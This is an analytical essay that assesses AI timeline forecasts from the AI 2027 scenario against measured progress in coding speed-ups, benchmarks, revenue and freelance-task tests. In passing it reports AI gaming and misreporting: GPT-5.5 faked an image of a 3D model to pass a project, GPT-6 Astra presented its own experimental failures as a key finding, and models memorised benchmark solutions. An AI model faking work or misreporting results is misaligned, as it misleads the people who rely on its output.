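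Research as a whole speeds up less than that, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on the same number of chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that if computing power for experiments doesn't change, the research speed-up is roughly the labour speed-up raised to the power 0.55. A labour speed-up of 1.33x would then speed up research by about 1.17x. He thought any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 was somewhat plausible, which would give 1.09x to 1.22x.

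Finally, Greenblatt attributed about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Faster researchers speed up only the algorithmic part, so overall progress becomes about 1.11 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for larger coding speed-ups, again assuming that coding is half of the work.

| Coding | Labour | AI research | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
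| 2x | 1.33x | 1.17x | 1.11x |
| 4x | 1.60x | 1.30x | 1.20x |
| 20x | 1.90x | 1.43x | 1.28x |
| Instant | 2x | 1.46x | 1.31x |

These figures assume that research always needs coding and other work in the same proportions. But researchers could run experiments that need more code as AI makes coding faster, and AI also helps with reading, writing and analysis. The real gains would then be larger than those in the table.

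So it matters a great deal what Anthropic's staff meant by 4x. If they meant that AI was as useful as doing everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, then by Greenblatt's formula research would be about 2.15 times faster and progress about 1.75 times faster. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, but said that if he believed it, his median estimate of the wait for an automated coder would fall from four years to about 1.3. His own low-confidence guess was about 1.55x for labour as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering.

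Anthropic didn't think the 4x productivity gain from its staff poll meant a dramatic acceleration either. It estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that reaching 2x would take a productivity gain of roughly 40x. Greenblatt thought a gain of about 5x would be enough to double the pace if it applied to all labour, and understood the AI Futures model to require about 8x. Anthropic hadn't published the question it asked its staff, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they disagreed with Anthropic about how research works or only about what the poll meant.

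By the same formula, Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55x speedup in labour would make research about 1.27 times as fast as it would be without AI. AI 2027 depicted a 1.5x research speedup for early 2026, which would have required researchers to do everything about twice as fast. If his guess was right, AI was speeding up research in spring 2026 by roughly half as much as in the scenario, even though coding agents were in everyday use by then.

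### Extrapolating the speed-up

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August 2026, extrapolated the coding speed-up, as Kokotajlo had wanted to do in December. It used each author's own estimates, based on the trials, polls and other people's judgement. The project came to prefer this method over time horizons and revenue for predicting when the automated coder would arrive.

The method assumes that the speed-up minus one, which is AI's contribution, grows exponentially. The months remaining are then

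months = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at AI companies twice as fast in August 2026, that the part of the speed-up above 1x was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20x speed-up. At that rate, the speed-up would be 3x after five months, 5x after 10, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20, and would reach 20x after about 21 months, in May 2028.

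He treated METR's 1.04x as roughly a lower bound for the current speed-up, and his own estimate was well below the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. He also used a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI was speeding up AI research labour by 1.7x, which suggested a higher figure for coding alone.

The evidence for the five-month doubling time is weaker. Kokotajlo noted that the speed-up reported in Anthropic's polls had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The part above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview's capability was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. He settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

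He accepted that the staff were probably overestimating, but argued that this would hardly affect the doubling time unless the bias was also growing. That is right if people always exaggerate by the same proportion. If Anthropic's staff reported twice AI's true contribution both times, the true contribution still grew twelvefold. But the bias may well have grown, because people with better agents tend to take on more low-value work and then count it as time saved. Anthropic had also polled different people each time. Starting from the 1.5x of August 2025 would make the doubling time about three months instead of two.

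METR's survey points to slower growth. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, which implies that the added value doubled about every seven months. The median respondent expected AI to make their work only 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. These are estimates of value, which probably rises more slowly than coding speed.

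Changing one of Kokotajlo's numbers at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| 32x needed, as in the full AI Futures model | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | February 2029 |
| Speed-up now 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Speed-up now 1.2x, as for METR's returning developers | May 2029 |
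| Speed-up now 1.04x, as for METR's new developers | April 2030 |

The method has a clear advantage over time horizons because the date it gives depends little on the speed-up required. Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months. The date depends far more on the present speed-up, and estimates of that from trials and surveys differ enough to move the date by more than two and a half years. METR's figures describe open-source developers using older tools, so the dates in the last two rows are probably too late, but there was no trial of engineers at an AI company to replace those figures.

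Kokotajlo's overall median in August was November 2027, earlier than this simple calculation suggests. He took it mostly from the full model, in which doublings become shorter as AI takes over more of the coding. Lifland's median was January 2030. Both forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

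## How AI 2027's predictions scored against events

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that events were going "somewhat slower" than AI 2027, without giving a figure. On 12 February 2026, the AI Futures Project published his and Lifland's scorecard of the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace on the predictions they could measure, and they judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

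### From 15 predictions to one number

AI Futures calculated a pace of progress for each measurable prediction. In its simplest form, this is the time a change took in the scenario divided by the time it took in reality. A pace of 1x means the change took as long as it did in the scenario, and 0.5x means it took twice as long.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, rose more slowly than AI 2027 predicted for the leading company. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. That is about 0.4 times the predicted pace (2.5 divided by 6), close to the 44% that Lifland later quoted for valuations.

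The AI Futures Project graded 15 predictions and found that progress ran at a mean of 75% and a median of 84% of the pace AI 2027 depicted. It preferred to group the predictions into categories and average the categories, which gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. The category averages are lower because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

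A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the seven compute predictions all have a pace of 1x, and the other eight, two in each of four other categories, have a pace of 0.55x. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55) ÷ 15, or 76%. The average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.55) ÷ 5, or 64%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category so that computing power would not dominate, because most of their uncertainty is about how capable an AI a given amount of compute will produce. That is a good reason, and the seven compute measures are not independent tests anyway, since they all track the same building boom. But averaging by category also gives the AI research speed-up, which they can only guess at, as much weight as all the compute figures together.

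### Benchmarks, money and computing power

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run, late 2025 | 10²⁷ operations | probably little or no larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |
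| AI research speed-up, end of 2025 | well above its early 2025 level | about the level the authors had first assumed for early 2025 |

The scorecard also included 80% time horizons, which were on schedule against the April model and well behind the misdrawn curve.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The AI gets the code and a description of a fault, and its repair counts as correct if it passes tests the AI can't see. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%. It actually rose 2.5 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score.

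*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post from early October, graded the same prediction much less harshly. It used the 82% score that Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, and concluded that the scenario's August predictions had come true about a month late. That is a pace of 0.8x, because progress predicted to take four months took five. The 82% came from letting the model attempt each problem many times and picking the most promising attempt, whereas 74.5% is a score for single attempts.

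A commenter replied that anyone who counts such scores must also count them for the starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 70.3% that way, so the best score had risen 12 points in six months, while the scenario required 15 in five. By that calculation, progress was a third slower than predicted. Most of the gain had come by May, and the best score rose only 1.8 points in the next four months.

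AI 2027's forecast was closer on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks such as editing slides. It predicted a score of 65% for mid-2025. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% in late September, and a few days later an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70%, roughly matching a skilled person. Both scores came from a corrected version of the test, which changed some results considerably. OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% to 36%.

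Revenue was the clearest case of events moving faster than the scenario. In AI 2027, the leading company reaches $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, less than three times OpenAI's $20 billion. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading company's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. Valuations were far behind schedule in the February scorecard, but by the spring Lifland thought they had roughly caught up. Such a quick recovery suggests that valuations reflect investors' mood more than AI progress.

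Companies built data centres at about the predicted rate, but the largest single training run may have been smaller than predicted. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 took 10²⁷ operations to train, 50 times as many as GPT-4. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, but they could not rule it out because companies disclose so little about training.

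### The trouble with SWE-bench Verified

Eleven days after the scorecard appeared, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the descriptions didn't specify.

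That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. If a model could pass none of them without inside knowledge, the highest score it could get honestly, however capable it was, would be about 84%, just below the 85% that AI 2027 forecast.

This ceiling is rough. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, now labeled "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, so a model might have legitimately reached 90% or more. Epoch AI also reported that the scores it measured rose significantly in February 2026 when it improved its testing software, with no change to the models.

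The benchmark also inflated scores because its problems and solutions are public. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. In one case, its reasoning referred to release notes for a later version of the software, which showed what the hidden test required.

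Scores eventually went well past the supposed ceiling. One of the benchmark's creators gave the top score as 93.9% in kmdupree's April 2026 thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Nobody can tell from that score how much of it reflects memorization rather than skill.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. It reported that the best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then audited that test for flaws too. So although slow progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was one of the scorecard's most prominent misses, it is weak evidence that AI's coding ability fell behind the scenario.

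### What other forecasters expected

Some of AI 2027's errors were common at the time. AI Digest, a group that Lifland co-founded, asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast where AI would be a year later, and 421 responded. As a group they expected fast progress, with half of them predicting that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

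| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
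| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting values for SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.

The forecasters overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified. They were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and they underestimated progress on OSWorld and Cybench. A scorecard that gave more weight to hacking or computer use would therefore have made AI progress in 2025 look faster. These results also suggest that the error on SWE-bench Verified was partly due to the benchmark itself.

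The forecasters also underestimated revenue, which was nearly twice their median forecast. This was partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion a year, when the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters also assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, their assumption would have produced at most $19 billion.

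One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been "somewhat too bullish" about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue. They noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite mistakes, overestimating AI's usefulness and underestimating its test scores.

AI 2027 predicted revenue better than the survey's median did, though it had the advantage of being written a few months later. If AI had disappointed in practical use during 2025, the disappointment should have been most visible in revenue. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips companies use to serve customers, so it isn't a pure measure of capability, but revenue in 2025 is hard to reconcile with a broad slowdown.

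### The descriptive predictions

Lifland and Kokotajlo also reviewed the scenario's text for 2025, which describes companies advertising AI agents as personal assistants that few people use. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that such agents struggled to find users. Coding agents did much better, as the scenario predicted. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected. AI 2027 had also depicted people giving these agents instructions through Slack or Teams, but few did.

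AI 2027's clearest miss was how close the race between companies would be. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it in the story, but AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. One reader doubted that any company was in the lead, because each was ahead in different areas. The reader also pointed out that the public now got the best coding models about a month after the companies' own staff, and one of the authors agreed in the comments that AI Futures Project should have mentioned this. AI 2027's plot depends on a company making rapid progress in secret with a model nobody else has, which is harder to imagine when rivals are weeks behind and customers are using nearly the same model.

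AI Futures was less sure how to grade two other predictions. AI 2027 had said that public chatbots would no longer misbehave as badly as in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but this was partly because users had goaded it, and the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked. AI Futures also counted AI's potential to help make biological weapons as on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader objected that the companies had done so as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger.

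The result "most predictions on pace" is weaker than it sounds. The authors acknowledged that some of the statements, such as those about how companies train a model to follow a written specification, were already true in April 2025. Others described a trend that few informed people would have disputed. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* said that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have made much larger errors about 2025. Critics of the scenario mostly disputed its depiction of 2027.

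### From a pace to a date

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the pace to revise the scenario's dates. AI 2027 depicts the takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, as filling 2027. The year begins 21 months after the scenario's publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become 32 and 33 months become 51, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Applying the same arithmetic to the other totals gives very different dates:

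| Pace | Which estimate | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest average by category | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | February, the authors' overall figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | February, mean of single predictions | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% | February, median of single predictions | April 2027 | July 2028 |

AI Futures then corrected the estimate because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which the pace measured in 2025 could not reflect. It first adjusted its December model to produce a takeoff on the stretched dates, assuming growth continued at current rates, and then put the expected slowdown back in. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The later date moved further than the earlier one because the slowdown had longer to take effect.

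Even the corrected start of mid-2028 was earlier than Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation, which was 2029 at the time, and Lifland's, which was in the early 2030s. The scorecard was therefore no reason for them to postpone their forecasts further. Progress at 65% of the scenario's speed was well behind the scenario but slightly ahead of Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast, because his median then implied a speed of about 60%.

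### Problems with a single pace

The pace of AI progress measured in 2025 tests only the trends that AI 2027 extended through 2026, not the acceleration it depicts once AI does much of the research. Applying that pace to the whole scenario assumes that whatever slowed AI in 2025 will slow it equally in 2027.

If only the ordinary trends are slow, the takeoff might start in December 2027 but still last one year, as in the story, and end in December 2028. If AI helps researchers less than the authors assumed, the takeoff could last far longer than the 18 months that a constant pace implies. AI 2027 said that the events of 2027 might plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster.

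Assuming a constant pace is especially misleading for the AI research speed-up. Its pace was only 17%, mostly because AI Futures had lowered its estimate for early 2025 after METR's trial. Extending that pace would put full coding automation in 2035. But Kokotajlo said the speed-up had been growing about as fast as expected, from a lower starting point. In that case, it was about seven and a half months behind at the end of 2025 and would stay that far behind, which would put full coding automation in August 2027. AI Futures acknowledged that pace was an awkward measure for this item and that its grade was arguably too harsh.

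The authors also judged a short period. They counted nothing after 31 December 2025, which left nine months of progress, and less for the mid-2025 benchmarks. When a prediction covers only four months, a two-month delay lowers its pace to 67%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and chose which predictions to include, how to group them and how to estimate things that nobody had measured. There is no clear sign that they favoured themselves. They published the individual grades in a spreadsheet and chose 65% as the overall figure when they could have defended 75% or 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027* and its comments gave paces of about 0.8x and 0.67x for SWE-bench Verified, so outsiders were no harsher on that item than Lifland and Kokotajlo. But nobody outside the project has regraded all 15 predictions, and the choice of average alone moves the start of the takeoff by up to a year.

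### The August 2026 regrading

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project noted on the February scorecard that newer data suggested progress was running at about 75% of the pace AI 2027 depicted. When it completed the full regrading in August, it estimated roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

Part of the increase may come from changes to the list. The project removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had done badly. It also removed the compute predictions for late 2025, most of which had done well, and one about the leading Chinese company's computing power, for lack of data. It also began making separate estimates of how much public models and the companies' internal models speed up research, after using one number for both in February. Dropping old predictions makes sense when newer ones cover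 the same topics, but it means the rise from 65% doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up in 2026.

The research speed-up was still far behind the other measures, again partly because of the revised starting estimate. The project's largest error was about public attention. AI 2027 predicted that many more people would name AI as an important issue, but the survey the authors used showed no increase. The authors nevertheless thought AI was clearly more prominent than a year earlier. AI Digest's forecasters made a similar mistake.

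AI Futures called the scenario's chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", "very on-point", but considered the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In that chapter, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and directs most new chips to one enormous site. AI Futures thought it would have heard if this had happened. Some details were close. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones, compared with six in the story, and the scenario's estimate that China had 12% of the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable. AI 2027 had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, but AI Futures doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that standard.

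The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo was struck that his other methods, which extrapolated time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue, gave such similar dates. The agreement is less impressive because he chose the settings for all of them, and the project conceded that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. He gave the scorecard little weight, moving his forecast for the automated coder only one month earlier because of it.

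## Uneven abilities and real-world constraints

The AI Futures scorecard measured progress mainly by test scores, money and computing power. A sceptic could accept every figure in it and still think a transformation in 2027 very unlikely because AI's abilities are uneven and society changes slowly, the two reasons Malcolm Murray gave in the Guardian in January 2026.

The argument is that AI companies train their models heavily on work that software can score, such as code that has to pass tests, and the models do best on it. Real jobs also include work that software can't score, like writing clear documentation or deciding which of several problems matters most. A company can replace a worker only when AI does the whole job acceptably. The timing therefore depends on AI's weakest skill among those the job needs, while test scores mostly show its strongest ones. Once AI can do the job, employers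 still have to reorganise, and governments have to change procedures they have built up over decades.

Small error rates also compound over a project with many steps. Suppose a project has 20 steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If mistakes are independent and any mistake spoils the result, AI succeeds at only about 36% of such projects.

This is a good argument against reading dates off benchmark scores. But it combines three claims, which would delay different things:

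| Claim | What it would delay | AI Futures milestones affected |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven ability delays the automation of coding | An AI company handing all its programming to AI | Automated coder, and everything that depends on it |
| Bottlenecks delay AI research | The gain in research speed from faster coding | Superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, and to a lesser extent the automated coder |
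| Social inertia delays effects on the economy | Changes to jobs, government and the armed forces | None directly |

AI Futures defines its milestones by what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher only have to work inside one AI company, whose staff are keen to use them. An automated coder may be worse than people at some programming tasks if it makes up for this on others. But it can't fail completely at important ones, because coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

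TED-AI is a broader milestone that covers nearly all mental work, so weaknesses outside programming would delay it. Slow adoption would not delay it, because the AI would qualify even if no employer used it.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small test of whether AI-written code was usable. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in METR's productivity trial. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, roughly as expected from its one-hour time horizon.

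METR's staff then read 15 of the solutions and judged that none was ready to use. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a solution, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests.

Taken literally, those estimates mean that starting from the agent's draft would save almost half the work, yet AI slowed developers down in METR's trial. One likely reason is that METR's reviewers could compare each draft with the finished human version, while developers in the trial had to write instructions, wait for the output and then find the faults themselves. METR thought the difference between working code and usable code helped explain how a model with a one-hour horizon could slow people down on hour-long tasks.

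If so, Murray's point is closer to the forecasters' reasons than their statements suggest. The slowdown was one of Lifland's reasons for his July 2025 revision, so uneven ability probably contributed indirectly to that revision. The AI Futures Project also wrote in December that benchmarks were only a proxy for real-world abilities.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used newer models and better-qualified judges. Pull requests (PRs) are proposed changes to a project's code, and "main" is the project's official version. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

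The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

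METR did not claim that this was a fundamental limit. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their code after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The faults also became less serious in later models. Maintainers accepted only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's work than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only problems of code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on those. Acceptance seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but more than half of that difference disappears when only models that were the best available at release are compared.

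OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found the opposite fault, tests that rejected correct code. METR looked for this fault and found it in only one of 27 problems. The results are compatible because OpenAI audited problems that its o3 model kept failing, where faulty tests would be more common. The benchmark can therefore understate AI's ability on the hardest problems and still overstate how much AI-written code a project could use.

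### Research beyond coding

In its February scorecard, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI was helping a good deal with coding but less with other parts of AI research. It added that it had never predicted AI would be great at all of them. Limited computing power for experiments also holds research back.

Epoch AI tested how well AI could do the other parts of research by giving models its staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job. AI failed every task, although he expected this to change by the end of the decade. In a larger test that autumn, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

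Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra let the models it was testing generate so little text that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Learning from experiments is part of research taste, so mistakes like this could delay the step from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher.

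In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

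There were no passes partly because of how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks as AI masters them, the number of passes will stay near zero however good AI becomes. The best average score is more informative, but it may also mislead, because a model can meet all the easy requirements and still fail the hard ones.

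Epoch AI has also begun testing directly whether AI can automate AI research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answered no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

Because AI abilities are uneven, success in another technical field, such as mathematics, is also weak evidence about when an automated coder will arrive. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

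### Freelance projects and computer use

The best evidence about TED-AI comes from a wider range of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Professionals, most of them freelancers on Upwork, had already completed these projects. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

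AI agents received the same written brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

That score was soon out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3%, or about 100 projects, for Fable 5.2 in November.

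Part of the rise came from a better setup for the agents. For the July results, each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

Errors that compound across steps may also help explain such a sudden rise. In a 20-step project, AI's success rate per step would only have to increase from 83% to 96% to raise its completion rate from 2.5% to 41.3%. AI with uneven abilities can complete almost no projects for a long time and then quickly start completing many more. So although the 2.5% rate was good evidence that AI could not do freelancers' work in 2025, it gave little reason to think that AI would need many more years to do it.

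The index has little bearing on the automated coder. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming because their grading website couldn't easily display it. They also left out projects that required dealing with other people, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that AI could do whole jobs.

The index makes it harder to justify extending time horizons beyond coding. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate did not fall as projects took people longer. AI couldn't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but it took only minutes to complete some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. AI Futures extends the horizon trend only to predict when coding will be fully automated, and longer coding tasks are generally harder for AI. It then converts AI's research ability into general ability by a method it called very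 rough, so its TED-AI dates deserve less confidence than its dates for the automated coder.

The remaining gaps may close faster if AI can judge work that simple tests can't. METR suggested in August 2025 that AI judges might provide the training signal that such work lacks. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and detecting this required opening the model itself. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it was better at comparing them than at deciding whether a client would accept their work.

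AI 2027 correctly predicted that few people would adopt computer-using agents in 2025, so low adoption did not mean that events were running behind the scenario. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety still considered computer use one of the agents' weakest skills, but it was improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

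Descriptions of AI's weaknesses have also changed. In January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* listed basic reasoning, long-term planning and autonomous action among those weaknesses. Ten months later, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI's unevenness no longer came down to simple errors, which made it harder to describe. Mollick considered Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but defined AGI by intellectual tasks done on a computer and noted that most jobs involve more than that.

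### Learning on the job

Kokotajlo took two limits seriously. The first is continual learning. A person who joins a company becomes more useful every month, but a model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it keeps what it learns on one job only if someone saves notes for it or trains it again. The second is data efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example. AI may need a great many examples to learn a skill that people can often pick up from a few.

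Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put more weight on such gaps. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he said it would take about a decade to build agents that could work like employees. He said current agents lacked continual learning and computer use, among other things, and objected to calling 2025 "the year of agents".

Kokotajlo's general reply was that AI has a record of overcoming supposed limits. In the AI Futures Project's December post, he joked that deep learning had hit walls only in the way that Godzilla does. This record is a good reason to doubt that any particular weakness is permanent, but it is a weaker reply to people who doubt the date, because a problem that takes five years to solve would still rule out full automation in 2027.

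He also argued more specifically that AI might automate research without learning as people do. A company could train on the experience of all its deployed agents, which might make up for poor data efficiency. It could also give agents very large stores of files, update its models regularly and quickly build training exercises for tasks the agents couldn't do. If research then accelerated, AI could help find the missing methods soon afterwards.

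These substitutes are plausible for coding, where a company can generate huge numbers of exercises and check the answers automatically. They look less promising for work that depends on judgement. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, and the model still produced a cluttered chart. Hong and colleagues found that AI generally did worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks. Kokotajlo wanted evidence on how quickly AI improves while working on a task, compared with people, and said it could move his forecast a lot in either direction.

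Murray attributed many people's longer timelines to AI's jagged performance, but Greenblatt and Lifland mostly gave other reasons for their 2025 revisions. The FutureSearch forecasters gave their late date in April 2025, so it was not a response to disappointments later in the year. Karpathy's reasons are the closest to Murray's, but he was disputing other people's optimism and did not say his own estimate had changed.

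### Slow institutions

AI 2027 depicts less social change in 2027 than its reputation suggests. Most of the year's dramatic events happen inside one company, and superintelligence arrives only in December. A reader can therefore expect governments and employers to take many years to adapt to AI and still find the scenario's dates for AI research plausible.

Slow adoption could delay AI research by leaving AI companies with too little revenue to buy chips. That didn't happen in 2025, when revenue grew faster than forecasters had expected. Shortages of energy, chips and investment could also hold AI companies back, but AI Futures already allowed for these in its December model.

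Institutions may not be the main reason AI's economic effects have lagged behind its test scores. Hong and colleagues suggested that AI's work often isn't good enough yet, since someone still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that meets 65% of the requirements. If so, the effects could come quickly once AI meets the full standard for a task, although they will still come slowly if Murray and Andrea Castagna are right about inertia.

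Epoch AI's experience fits the first account, because it partly automated its own chart-making once a model could do it reliably. But Epoch AI is a research group that studies AI, so its example is a better guide to how an AI company would behave than to how a defence ministry would.

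## Evidence from inside AI companies on the research speed-up

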